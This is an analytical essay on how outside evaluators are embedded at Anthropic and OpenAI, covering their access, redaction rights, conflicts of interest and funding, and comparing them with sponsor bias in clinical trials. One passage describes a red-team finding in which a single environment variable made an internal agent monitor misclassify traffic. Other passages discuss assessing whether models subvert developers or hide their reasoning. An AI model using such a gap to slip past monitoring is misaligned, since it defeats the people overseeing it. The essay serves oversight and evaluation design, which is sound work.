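Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information.

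The French technology site Clubic adds in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the categories for redaction are fixed in advance. This protects METR from objections that Anthropic thinks of only after reading a draft. If METR found that a monitor missed 30 of 100 planted violations, Anthropic could not remove the figure as confidential unless the list covered monitoring results. Under a general confidentiality clause, it might be able to.

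These terms are much better than those METR had for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March and May, when Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews. But the right to object publicly helps only if METR uses it. METR was reluctant to contest redactions in its Frontier Risk Report, and it now has more access to lose.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio may worry that a harsh review would hurt its chances of moving up. Anthropic could reduce that worry by publishing its criteria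 for promotion, which, according to Clubic, include keeping secrets and having enough skill and resources.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It says the evaluators get some of the resources its researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.

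Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its main complaints are about terms that OpenAI and the evaluators announced themselves.

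Apollo has published the most detail. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This improves on METR's redaction statements, which covered only what mattered to METR's own conclusions.

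| Arrangement | Approval before publication | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (summer pilot) | Only a broad summary, by agreement | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Required | Potentially anything, by withholding approval | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second tier | Not required | Narrow categories of information | May challenge removals publicly |
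| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Not required | Narrow categories of information | May challenge removals publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo says it will publish two reports | Confidential information, including evidence | May explain the effect on its conclusions and on readers |

Apollo also agreed, unusually, not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

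This rule has some merit, since a formal attestation might have made somebody check before Anthropic gave METR its wrong answer about training. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish the claim if the logs confirm it. If the logs no longer exist, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest to it, and readers will learn only that Apollo could not confirm something relevant to its conclusion.

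Apollo has also published the four claims it will assess: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, strong tests do not elicit subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Naming the claims beforehand makes it harder for either side to change the question later. Apollo's finding on the last claim matters most, because if a model could hide the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence that it had never tried.

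### The Forum's minimum conditions

Evaluators set out their own terms before any of these agreements. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, listed five conditions. More than 200 researchers had signed it by the time Reuters reported on the talks. The conditions are demanding when applied to Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Its work with Anthropic is due to cover adversarial testing, tests of safeguards, and assessments of whether models behave as intended.

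To protect evaluators' independence, the Forum wants them to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. It holds that no AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. Faculty does not meet the condition on other business if its parent company, Accenture, is counted. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A report that made customers wary of Claude could damage that business.

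Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work. The Forum does not prohibit this, because it objects only to payment that depends on the findings. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires its evaluators not to depend on it financially and thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. Until then, Faculty could publish its fee alongside Accenture's other income from Anthropic, so readers could judge how much Accenture has at stake.

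Goodfire may have a different conflict of interest at OpenAI. It plans to use its interpretability tools to monitor training, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, so if it later judges whether the model is well aligned, it will partly be judging its own work.

The Forum asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise to cover a range of risks. It also wants evaluators to be free to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.

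Anthropic and OpenAI have each engaged more than one evaluator, and Anthropic's include non-profits and a commercial firm, Faculty. But evaluators can check one another only where their work overlaps. Suppose two evaluators look for the same serious fault, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If one studies biological weapons and the other studies alignment, a fault in either area still has a 30% chance of going unnoticed. A second evaluator also doesn't help if both rely on the same set of transcripts and it leaves out the fault.

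Disagreements between evaluators are useful to readers only if both sides can publish. For example, METR and Faculty might reach different conclusions about whether Claude behaves as intended. METR could publish its view without approval, but Reuters reports that Anthropic's newer partners have more limited publication rights. If Anthropic blocked only the more critical of two reports, readers of the other might think the evaluators agreed.

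Employees' disagreements with their company are even harder to publish. Five of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey first gave a more worrying answer than the company later reported, which shows why readers might want to know about such disagreements. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer's private doubt about a safety claim would seem to count as information from a discussion with an employee. Apollo could hardly verify independently that the engineer held this doubt, so OpenAI would have to confirm its own employee's dissent. An exception for anonymous opinions would solve this by letting Apollo report, for example, that three of the eight engineers it interviewed disagreed with the company's conclusion.

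The Forum wants evaluators to publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and to have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board. It accepts a time-limited redaction process to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Without the time limit, a company could delay a report about a new model until people had stopped using it. When Anthropic named Faculty, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical, but the public can't check either without knowing the terms.

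A board can read evidence that the company has legitimately kept from the public. If METR tells readers that Anthropic removed the best evidence for a conclusion, directors could look at that evidence and decide whether the conclusion holds. Board review would put the evidence before people who can order a change, but it would not replace publication, since directors also have an interest in the company's success.

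Evaluators need protection from retaliation when they choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions. The Forum mentions retaliatory lawsuits and asks for funding that would continue after an unwelcome report. METR is fairly well placed on funding, having reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Faculty's work at Anthropic depends on Anthropic's money, so Anthropic could end it by declining to renew the contract. But even a well-funded evaluator like METR could lose access, and a minimum term would help prevent that. If Anthropic had to host METR for two years unless METR broke its security rules, Anthropic could not remove METR over a critical report during that time.

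The Forum asks for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. It also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. METR's terms at Anthropic nearly match these requests but exclude model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It also reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

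OpenAI's control over whom Apollo may speak to is a larger departure. An evaluator who wants to know whether a monitor works should speak to the engineer who has complained about it as well as the manager who built it. A company can prevent this without hiding anyone, by offering the people who seem most knowledgeable. Evaluators could avoid the problem by choosing some interviewees at random from the staff list.

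### Who funds the evaluators

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's own members do not meet its first condition. He finds that several of the Forum's twelve member organisations share board members, and he describes many of the twelve as part of a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at a philanthropic organisation linked to the movement.

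Bak-Coleman's main argument is about a structure in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that inspected oil companies. Using a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, he also asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of the assessors' conflicts.

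He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold their shares. He thinks this misses the point, because the public also has to perceive the evaluators as independent. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others had already made a similar criticism in October, arguing that METR was not truly independent of Anthropic because both had links to the AI safety movement. Clubic reports that METR points out that it refuses money from the large AI companies.

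METR's answer covers direct payments, but not donors who have stakes in AI companies or staff who may later want to work there. But Bak-Coleman documents only connections, and does not show that a funder changed any finding. The likely direction of the bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while one who gives because AI seems dangerous might prefer an alarming one. These pressures will not reliably cancel out, so readers still need to know which donors an evaluator depends on.

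His objection strengthens the case for having several evaluators, provided they do not all depend on the same people. A consultancy such as Accenture has a worse commercial conflict of interest than METR, but it doesn't rely on charitable donations. If Faculty and METR separately examined the same evidence and agreed, readers could trust the result more than if two non-profits with the same donors did.

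### Daily contact with staff

An evaluator working inside a company can discover things the company would not have thought to share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) gives an example from March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made the agents much less likely to be monitored. METR considered the flaw far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

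Charnock and colleagues also expect embedded evaluators to notice omissions, because they can compare what the company tells them with what they see. An evaluator who reads that people review every serious alert can attend the review meeting. In conversation, employees may also mention concerns they haven't raised with management.

Evaluators can also be influenced through conversation: six people who spend a year among capable colleagues who worry about safety may begin to share those colleagues' assumptions about which risks are realistic. Regulators call the extreme case capture, meaning that an overseer comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, see a broader form of capture in embedding itself. They argue that evaluation on the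 companies' terms makes a narrow, developer-centred purpose seem normal, at the expense of the wider public and of organisations that use AI. Chowdhury had signed the Forum's letter, which suggests that she would accept embedding on strict enough terms.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures that have been scrutinized for decades. He expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the internal documents. If he is right, METR will depend on Anthropic's staff to tell it which documents matter, and so will be more exposed to their view of the risks.

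Replacing evaluators after a fixed term would limit personal loyalties, but the team would lose knowledge. If a newcomer needs three months to learn the company's systems, then in a team of six who each stay a year and arrive at different times, one or two people would still be learning at any moment. With six-month terms, three would be. A term of a year or longer therefore seems better, perhaps with a colleague outside the company reading the drafts for assumptions the embedded team no longer notices.

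Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can leave to join a competitor of the company, to keep trade secrets from spreading. This could make capture more likely if it were the only restriction. A researcher who had been embedded at OpenAI would have to wait before joining Anthropic or Google but could join OpenAI at once, so OpenAI would become the most attractive next employer and the one the researcher had most reason not to offend.

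The American rules that Charnock and colleagues cite as precedents restrict moves to the company under review rather than to its competitors. Certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff face a similar limit on taking top financial jobs at a client. AI evaluators need this kind of rule at least as much as a ban on joining competitors. Both would make recruitment harder in a field with few qualified people, so evaluation organizations might have to offer higher pay or part of a salary during the waiting period.

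Other measures to protect secrets can also weaken independence. A company employee who watches evaluators may prevent leaks, but few engineers will criticise their managers with that person in the room. A company could instead log which files evaluators open and check what they take away, while leaving interviews private. METR asked for private staff interviews in a proposal it published the day before Anthropic announced its terms. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once also protects secrets, but it stops them from learning that one company has solved a problem another calls unavoidable.

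Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The evaluator would have full editorial control, with only a narrow right for the company to redact. But they also mention an exit clause that would let the company withdraw before publication, as one way to manage its legal and reputational risks. Such a clause, like the silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot, would undercut the evaluator's editorial control.

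Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out. A law could also let someone other than the company judge whether an evaluator is independent. California passed such a law in September 2026. It lets organisations earn an official designation by demonstrating their expertise, independence and methods, but it does not require developers to hire a designated organisation.

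## Clinical trials: what is known about sponsors who help interpret results

The AI cases are too few and too different to show how much a developer's involvement changes conclusions on average, and none has a control group. Medicine has better evidence. Drug companies fund many trials of their own products and often help to analyse them and write them up, and researchers have for decades compared these trials with trials that had other funding.

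### Results, conclusions and whether they match

The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug or device makers with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000. A sponsor might have paid part of the costs or run the whole study, so the review measures the effect of sponsorship in general, not only of help with interpretation.

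The reviewers calculated risk ratios by dividing the share of sponsored studies with a favourable result by the same share for other studies. They then pooled the ratios from all the papers with suitable data.

| What the reviewers compared | Pooled risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
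| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. If 90 of every 100 independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

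The last row bears most directly on interpretation because the reviewers compared each study's conclusion with its own results, which removes much of the effect of earlier choices, such as which drugs to test. A company that funds trials only of its most promising drugs will get more favourable results, and so more favourable conclusions, even if everyone interprets the results perfectly. But testing better drugs gives nobody a reason to write conclusions that the results don't support. METR made a similar comparison in a single case, between Anthropic's statement about its 16 employees and the answers those employees could have chosen.

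This evidence is also among the thinnest in the review. It comes from six papers, the interval almost reaches 1 (no difference), and judging whether a conclusion matches the results also requires interpreting them. The ratio also doesn't show who wrote the unsupported conclusions. ScienceNordic, reporting on an earlier edition of the review, describes publications that claimed a drug worked when the results did not support this, and others that played down a drug's negative effects.

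A study of meta-analyses of blood-pressure drug trials found a similar pattern, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Some drug studies more likely have favorable conclusions* (2007). The results of these meta-analyses, which pool several trials, had become much less likely to be biased, but their conclusions still tended to be too positive about the products of the companies involved.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

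Cochrane's pooled ratios don't show how much of the gap in results comes from companies choosing better drugs to test. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials of the same antidepressants or antipsychotics that had different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

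Across all the drugs Oostrom studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it faced the same competitors without that involvement. She found that most of this gap came from publication bias. Trials that favoured the manufacturer's drug were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when she added unpublished trials. She found no evidence that sponsors gained their advantage through the features of trial design she could observe, such as dose, trial length or patient age.

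Oostrom measured reported efficacy on a consistent set of outcomes, not the wording of conclusions, so her result is weak evidence about interpretation. It suggests that sponsors may mislead readers more by keeping trials out of print than by wording the published ones favorably. An AI developer could mislead readers in the same way if it can stop a report without disclosing it.

Later data on prominent trials also show favourable results for sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. They also favoured it in 91% of trials with at least one industry author, compared with 79% of those without. These rates may be high partly because doctors cite successful trials more often. Industry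 authors were also not assigned to trials at random, so their involvement may not explain the difference.

### Who analyses the data and who writes the paper

*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined how companies and academics divided the work in 200 trials. These were the most recent trials in leading medical journals that had only industry funding and at least one academic author. The table shows the share of trials in which each side took part, according to the published papers.

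| Stage | Company that funded the trial | Academic authors |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 92% | 84% |
| Data analysis | 73% | 40% |
| Reporting | 87% | 99% |

Academics almost always helped write the paper, but in about half of the trials the company or its contractors analysed the data without them. Academics carried out every stage without the company or a contractor in only eight trials (4%). The usual division of work resembles that of Anthropic's risk reports, which METR reviewed, more than that of METR's own measurements of time horizons.

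Rasmussen and colleagues also surveyed the lead academics, and 80 of the 200 answered. Most were content, and 67 were already working with the same company again or would do so. Three reported that the company had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements with it, mostly minor. One recalled that the sponsor had not wanted a placebo group, but the academics insisted on one for safety reasons and eventually got it. Another described a sponsor that wanted to "postpone and change the wording".

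These answers probably make the arrangement look better than it is. The survey covered only published trials, so it could not include an academic whose sponsor had blocked the paper. Rasmussen and Lundh (2018), in *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, add that a few lead academics had since taken full-time jobs in industry, and either declined to take part or could not be reached through their companies. Those who answered mentioned large grants, papers in prestigious journals and recognition from colleagues as benefits, all of which an academic might lose by quarrelling with a sponsor.

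The academics' accounts of who had control also need to be read carefully. Of the 80 who answered, 52 said that academics alone had the final say on the published paper, but 40 of those 52 papers had company employees as co-authors. Authors have to approve a paper before it is published under their names, so a company can have an approval right in practice even if the contract doesn't give it one. In 17 of the 80 trials, according to the survey, company staff or contractors helped with the design, analysis or writing, but the paper did not disclose their role.

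### Publication rights in trial contracts

*Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) describes a 2006 study in the medical journal JAMA, in which Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In half of the trials, the protocol (the trial's detailed plan) gave the sponsor ownership of the data, the right to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned this. In 16 trials the sponsor could see the data as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time and for any reason.

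Constraints on publishing trial results remained common. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Gøtzsche's team) reports constraints on publication in 41 of 44 protocols from 2004 and similar constraints in a more recent sample. None of the patients in the more recent sample had been told about them. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), a larger study, examined protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the protocols with an industry partner, 86% gave that partner a right to review or disapprove the manuscript.

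A right to review is much weaker than a right to disapprove, so the 86% does not mean that companies could veto that many papers. The protocols do not show how often companies used their rights, but they do show that a journal article can omit a veto that existed, which is also why OpenAI's published contract excerpts are useful.

Gøtzsche's team could do this work only because an outside body held the documents. Gornall reports that the researchers chose Danish trials after failing to get access to protocols in the UK. A national drug industry body later accused them of scientific misconduct over a study that Gornall calls apparently uncontroversial.

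### What sponsors do well

Sponsored trials are generally run with care. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to groups, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were 25% more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. An earlier review by Joel Lexchin and colleagues, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, likewise found no study showing that industry-funded research had poorer methods.

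Companies have money, experienced statisticians and detailed knowledge of their products. They also have to satisfy regulators, who may examine the analysis plan before anyone sees the results. *Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials* cites a study in which industry trials more often had results in public registries, although academic trials more often led to journal articles.

These strengths make a sponsored trial harder to dismiss, but they don't guarantee a sound conclusion. Cochrane's reviewers inferred that the standard quality checks don't measure the bias they found. Even in a well-run trial, the sponsor can choose a question that favors its product. *Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials* describes 577 trials involving the 15 companies with the most registered trials in 2006, of which only 18 compared active treatments from different companies. An AI developer can gain a similar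 advantage by choosing which questions an evaluator may investigate.

Some studies have found no link between funding and conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients and found no significant association, but only 11 of the trials had declared non-industry funding. Of these, 7 (64%) reached positive conclusions, compared with 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%). The ratio of these percentages, about 1.26, is close to Cochrane's pooled figures, so the study was probably too small to detect a bias of the usual size.

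### Writing the conclusion before knowing who won

In 1996 Gøtzsche proposed a way to keep authors from fitting their interpretation to the result they wanted. They would receive the results for two groups labelled A and B and write two complete papers, one assuming that A had received the new treatment and one assuming that B had. Only then would they find out which group was which.

Järvinen, Sihvonen and colleagues (2014) describe a simpler version in *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias*. Some of them had tried writing two papers and found it onerous. In the simpler version, the investigators agree on a short interpretation for each possible assignment, record both, and sign a promise to make no more changes. They then break the code and write one paper around the interpretation that applies. A team studying two ways of nailing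 broken shin bones found that this took only slightly longer than agreeing on a single interpretation.

The second trial they describe was less straightforward. It compared keyhole surgery for a worn knee cartilage with a sham operation. After 12 months there was almost no difference between the groups, so the conclusion was the same whichever group had received the surgery. The investigators dismissed signs of a difference at two months. Gordon Guyatt, who had not worked on the trial, read both interpretations and suggested that the investigators might have preferred a clear finding of no benefit. The investigators then went back to the data, saw that the groups had already differed before the operations, and found that the early difference disappeared after adjusting for this.

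Blinding could not remove this preference, because a finding of "no difference" doesn't depend on which group is which. An outside reader, rather than the investigators, noticed the problem. The adjustment may well have been correct, but the investigators made it after submitting a first version of the paper, and it restored the conclusion they were suspected of wanting. Järvinen and colleagues themselves recommend labelling any analysis added after the groups are revealed as exploratory.

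They call the method effective, but used it in two trials and did not compare it with ordinary interpretation. Guyatt, one of the paper's authors, helped develop the method. There is good evidence that the method is practical, but not yet that it reduces bias.

An invented example shows how it could work for AI. An evaluator gives a developer's new model and its predecessor the same 20 office tasks, ten times each, and counts the runs in which a model does something the user did not authorise. A colleague replaces the models' names with A and B. The evaluator then notices that two of the tasks have ambiguous instructions.

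| | All 20 tasks | Without the two ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 200 runs (9%) | 8 of 180 runs (4.4%) |
| Model B | 6 of 200 runs (3%) | 4 of 180 runs (2.2%) |

Across all 20 tasks, A oversteps three times as often as B, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Without the two ambiguous tasks, chance could easily explain the difference, so the conclusion depends on whether those tasks count. Knowing which model was its new one would give the developer a reason to call the tasks broken (if it was A) or to keep them (if it was B). Because the developer doesn't know, it has to argue about the tasks themselves.

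Suppose both sides agree to keep the two tasks, because real users also give ambiguous instructions. They also agree to publish the other column, as METR did when it published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under several scoring rules. They then write two conclusions. If A is the new model, it oversteps about three times as often as its predecessor, mostly when instructions are ambiguous. If B is the new model, it oversteps about a third as often. Both sides sign, and the colleague reveals that A is the new model. The developer can still object to the two tasks, but it would have to explain why it accepted them before it knew which model was which.

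The developer's engineers might recognise their models from the transcripts, or know the older model's usual score, so they would have to comment on the task descriptions and a summary table before seeing anything else. The method also needs two models to compare, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to know whether a single model could help someone build a weapon. That evaluator can preregister its conclusions instead, as AISI does. A developer with the right to approve the report could still block it after learning that A was the new model.

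### Registering the question in advance

Trial registration can expose blocked publication, because investigators enter a trial in a public register before it begins and others can notice if the results never appear. A pre-specified analysis plan states the main outcome and the statistical method before anyone has seen the data. Readers who can compare the plan with the paper can tell whether the investigators switched to a more favorable outcome.

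From 2005, a group of leading medical journals required trials to be registered as a condition of publication. Oostrom found that the advantage for sponsored drugs was significantly smaller after this change, and smaller among trials registered on the American site ClinicalTrials.gov than among unregistered ones. Registration may not be the only cause, since attitudes to transparency and rules on reporting results were changing at the same time.

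Favourable results are common even when a trial's protocol is public. Among the most-cited trials with industry sponsorship, the sponsor's product did well in 90% of those with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. A company can follow its protocol exactly and still have chosen to test its drug against a weak competitor.

An AI evaluator could register the model's code name, the tasks, the rule for scoring cheating, and the scores that would support each conclusion. If the developer worried about revealing an unreleased product, an outside body could keep the entry sealed until the release or a fixed date. Without the fixed date, a developer could keep the entry secret forever by cancelling the release. AISI would achieve the same purpose by publishing its existing plans.

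No plan will anticipate every broken tool or forgotten log file, and an evaluator shouldn't publish a score it knows to be wrong just because the plan required it. The evaluator can publish both the planned result and the corrected one, and say who proposed the correction and when. The developer could then point out faults after seeing the score, but readers would know it had.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

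Most of the medical evidence on sponsorship concerns whether drugs work, which is more like asking how capable a model is. Trials' findings on harms are closer to tests for dangerous behaviour, so they matter most for AI safety testing, but the evidence on them is the weakest. Cochrane had only four papers on harms, which it rated as very low quality, and its confidence interval was so wide that sponsorship might make favourable findings either less common or much more common.

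A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look more effective, but an AI developer does not always want a higher score, so the bias could change direction from one test to the next. Studies of funding also don't measure the main pressure on an unpaid evaluator like METR, which is its need for access to the next model.

Outsiders could detect bias in drug trials because companies had to give protocols to ethics committees and full reports to regulators. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) describes how researchers compare such documents with the published papers, and how legal settlements have released companies' internal files. AI evaluation has few equivalent sources. If developers had to file their evaluators' first drafts with a regulator, researchers could later measure how often the drafts changed after the developer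 commented, and in which direction.

Medicine also has many trials of the same drugs. Oostrom could compare Wyeth's trials of Effexor with trials run by others because the drug stayed the same for years and other researchers could obtain it. An AI developer controls access to an unreleased model and may replace it before anyone can repeat the test. Even after release, the developer can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.
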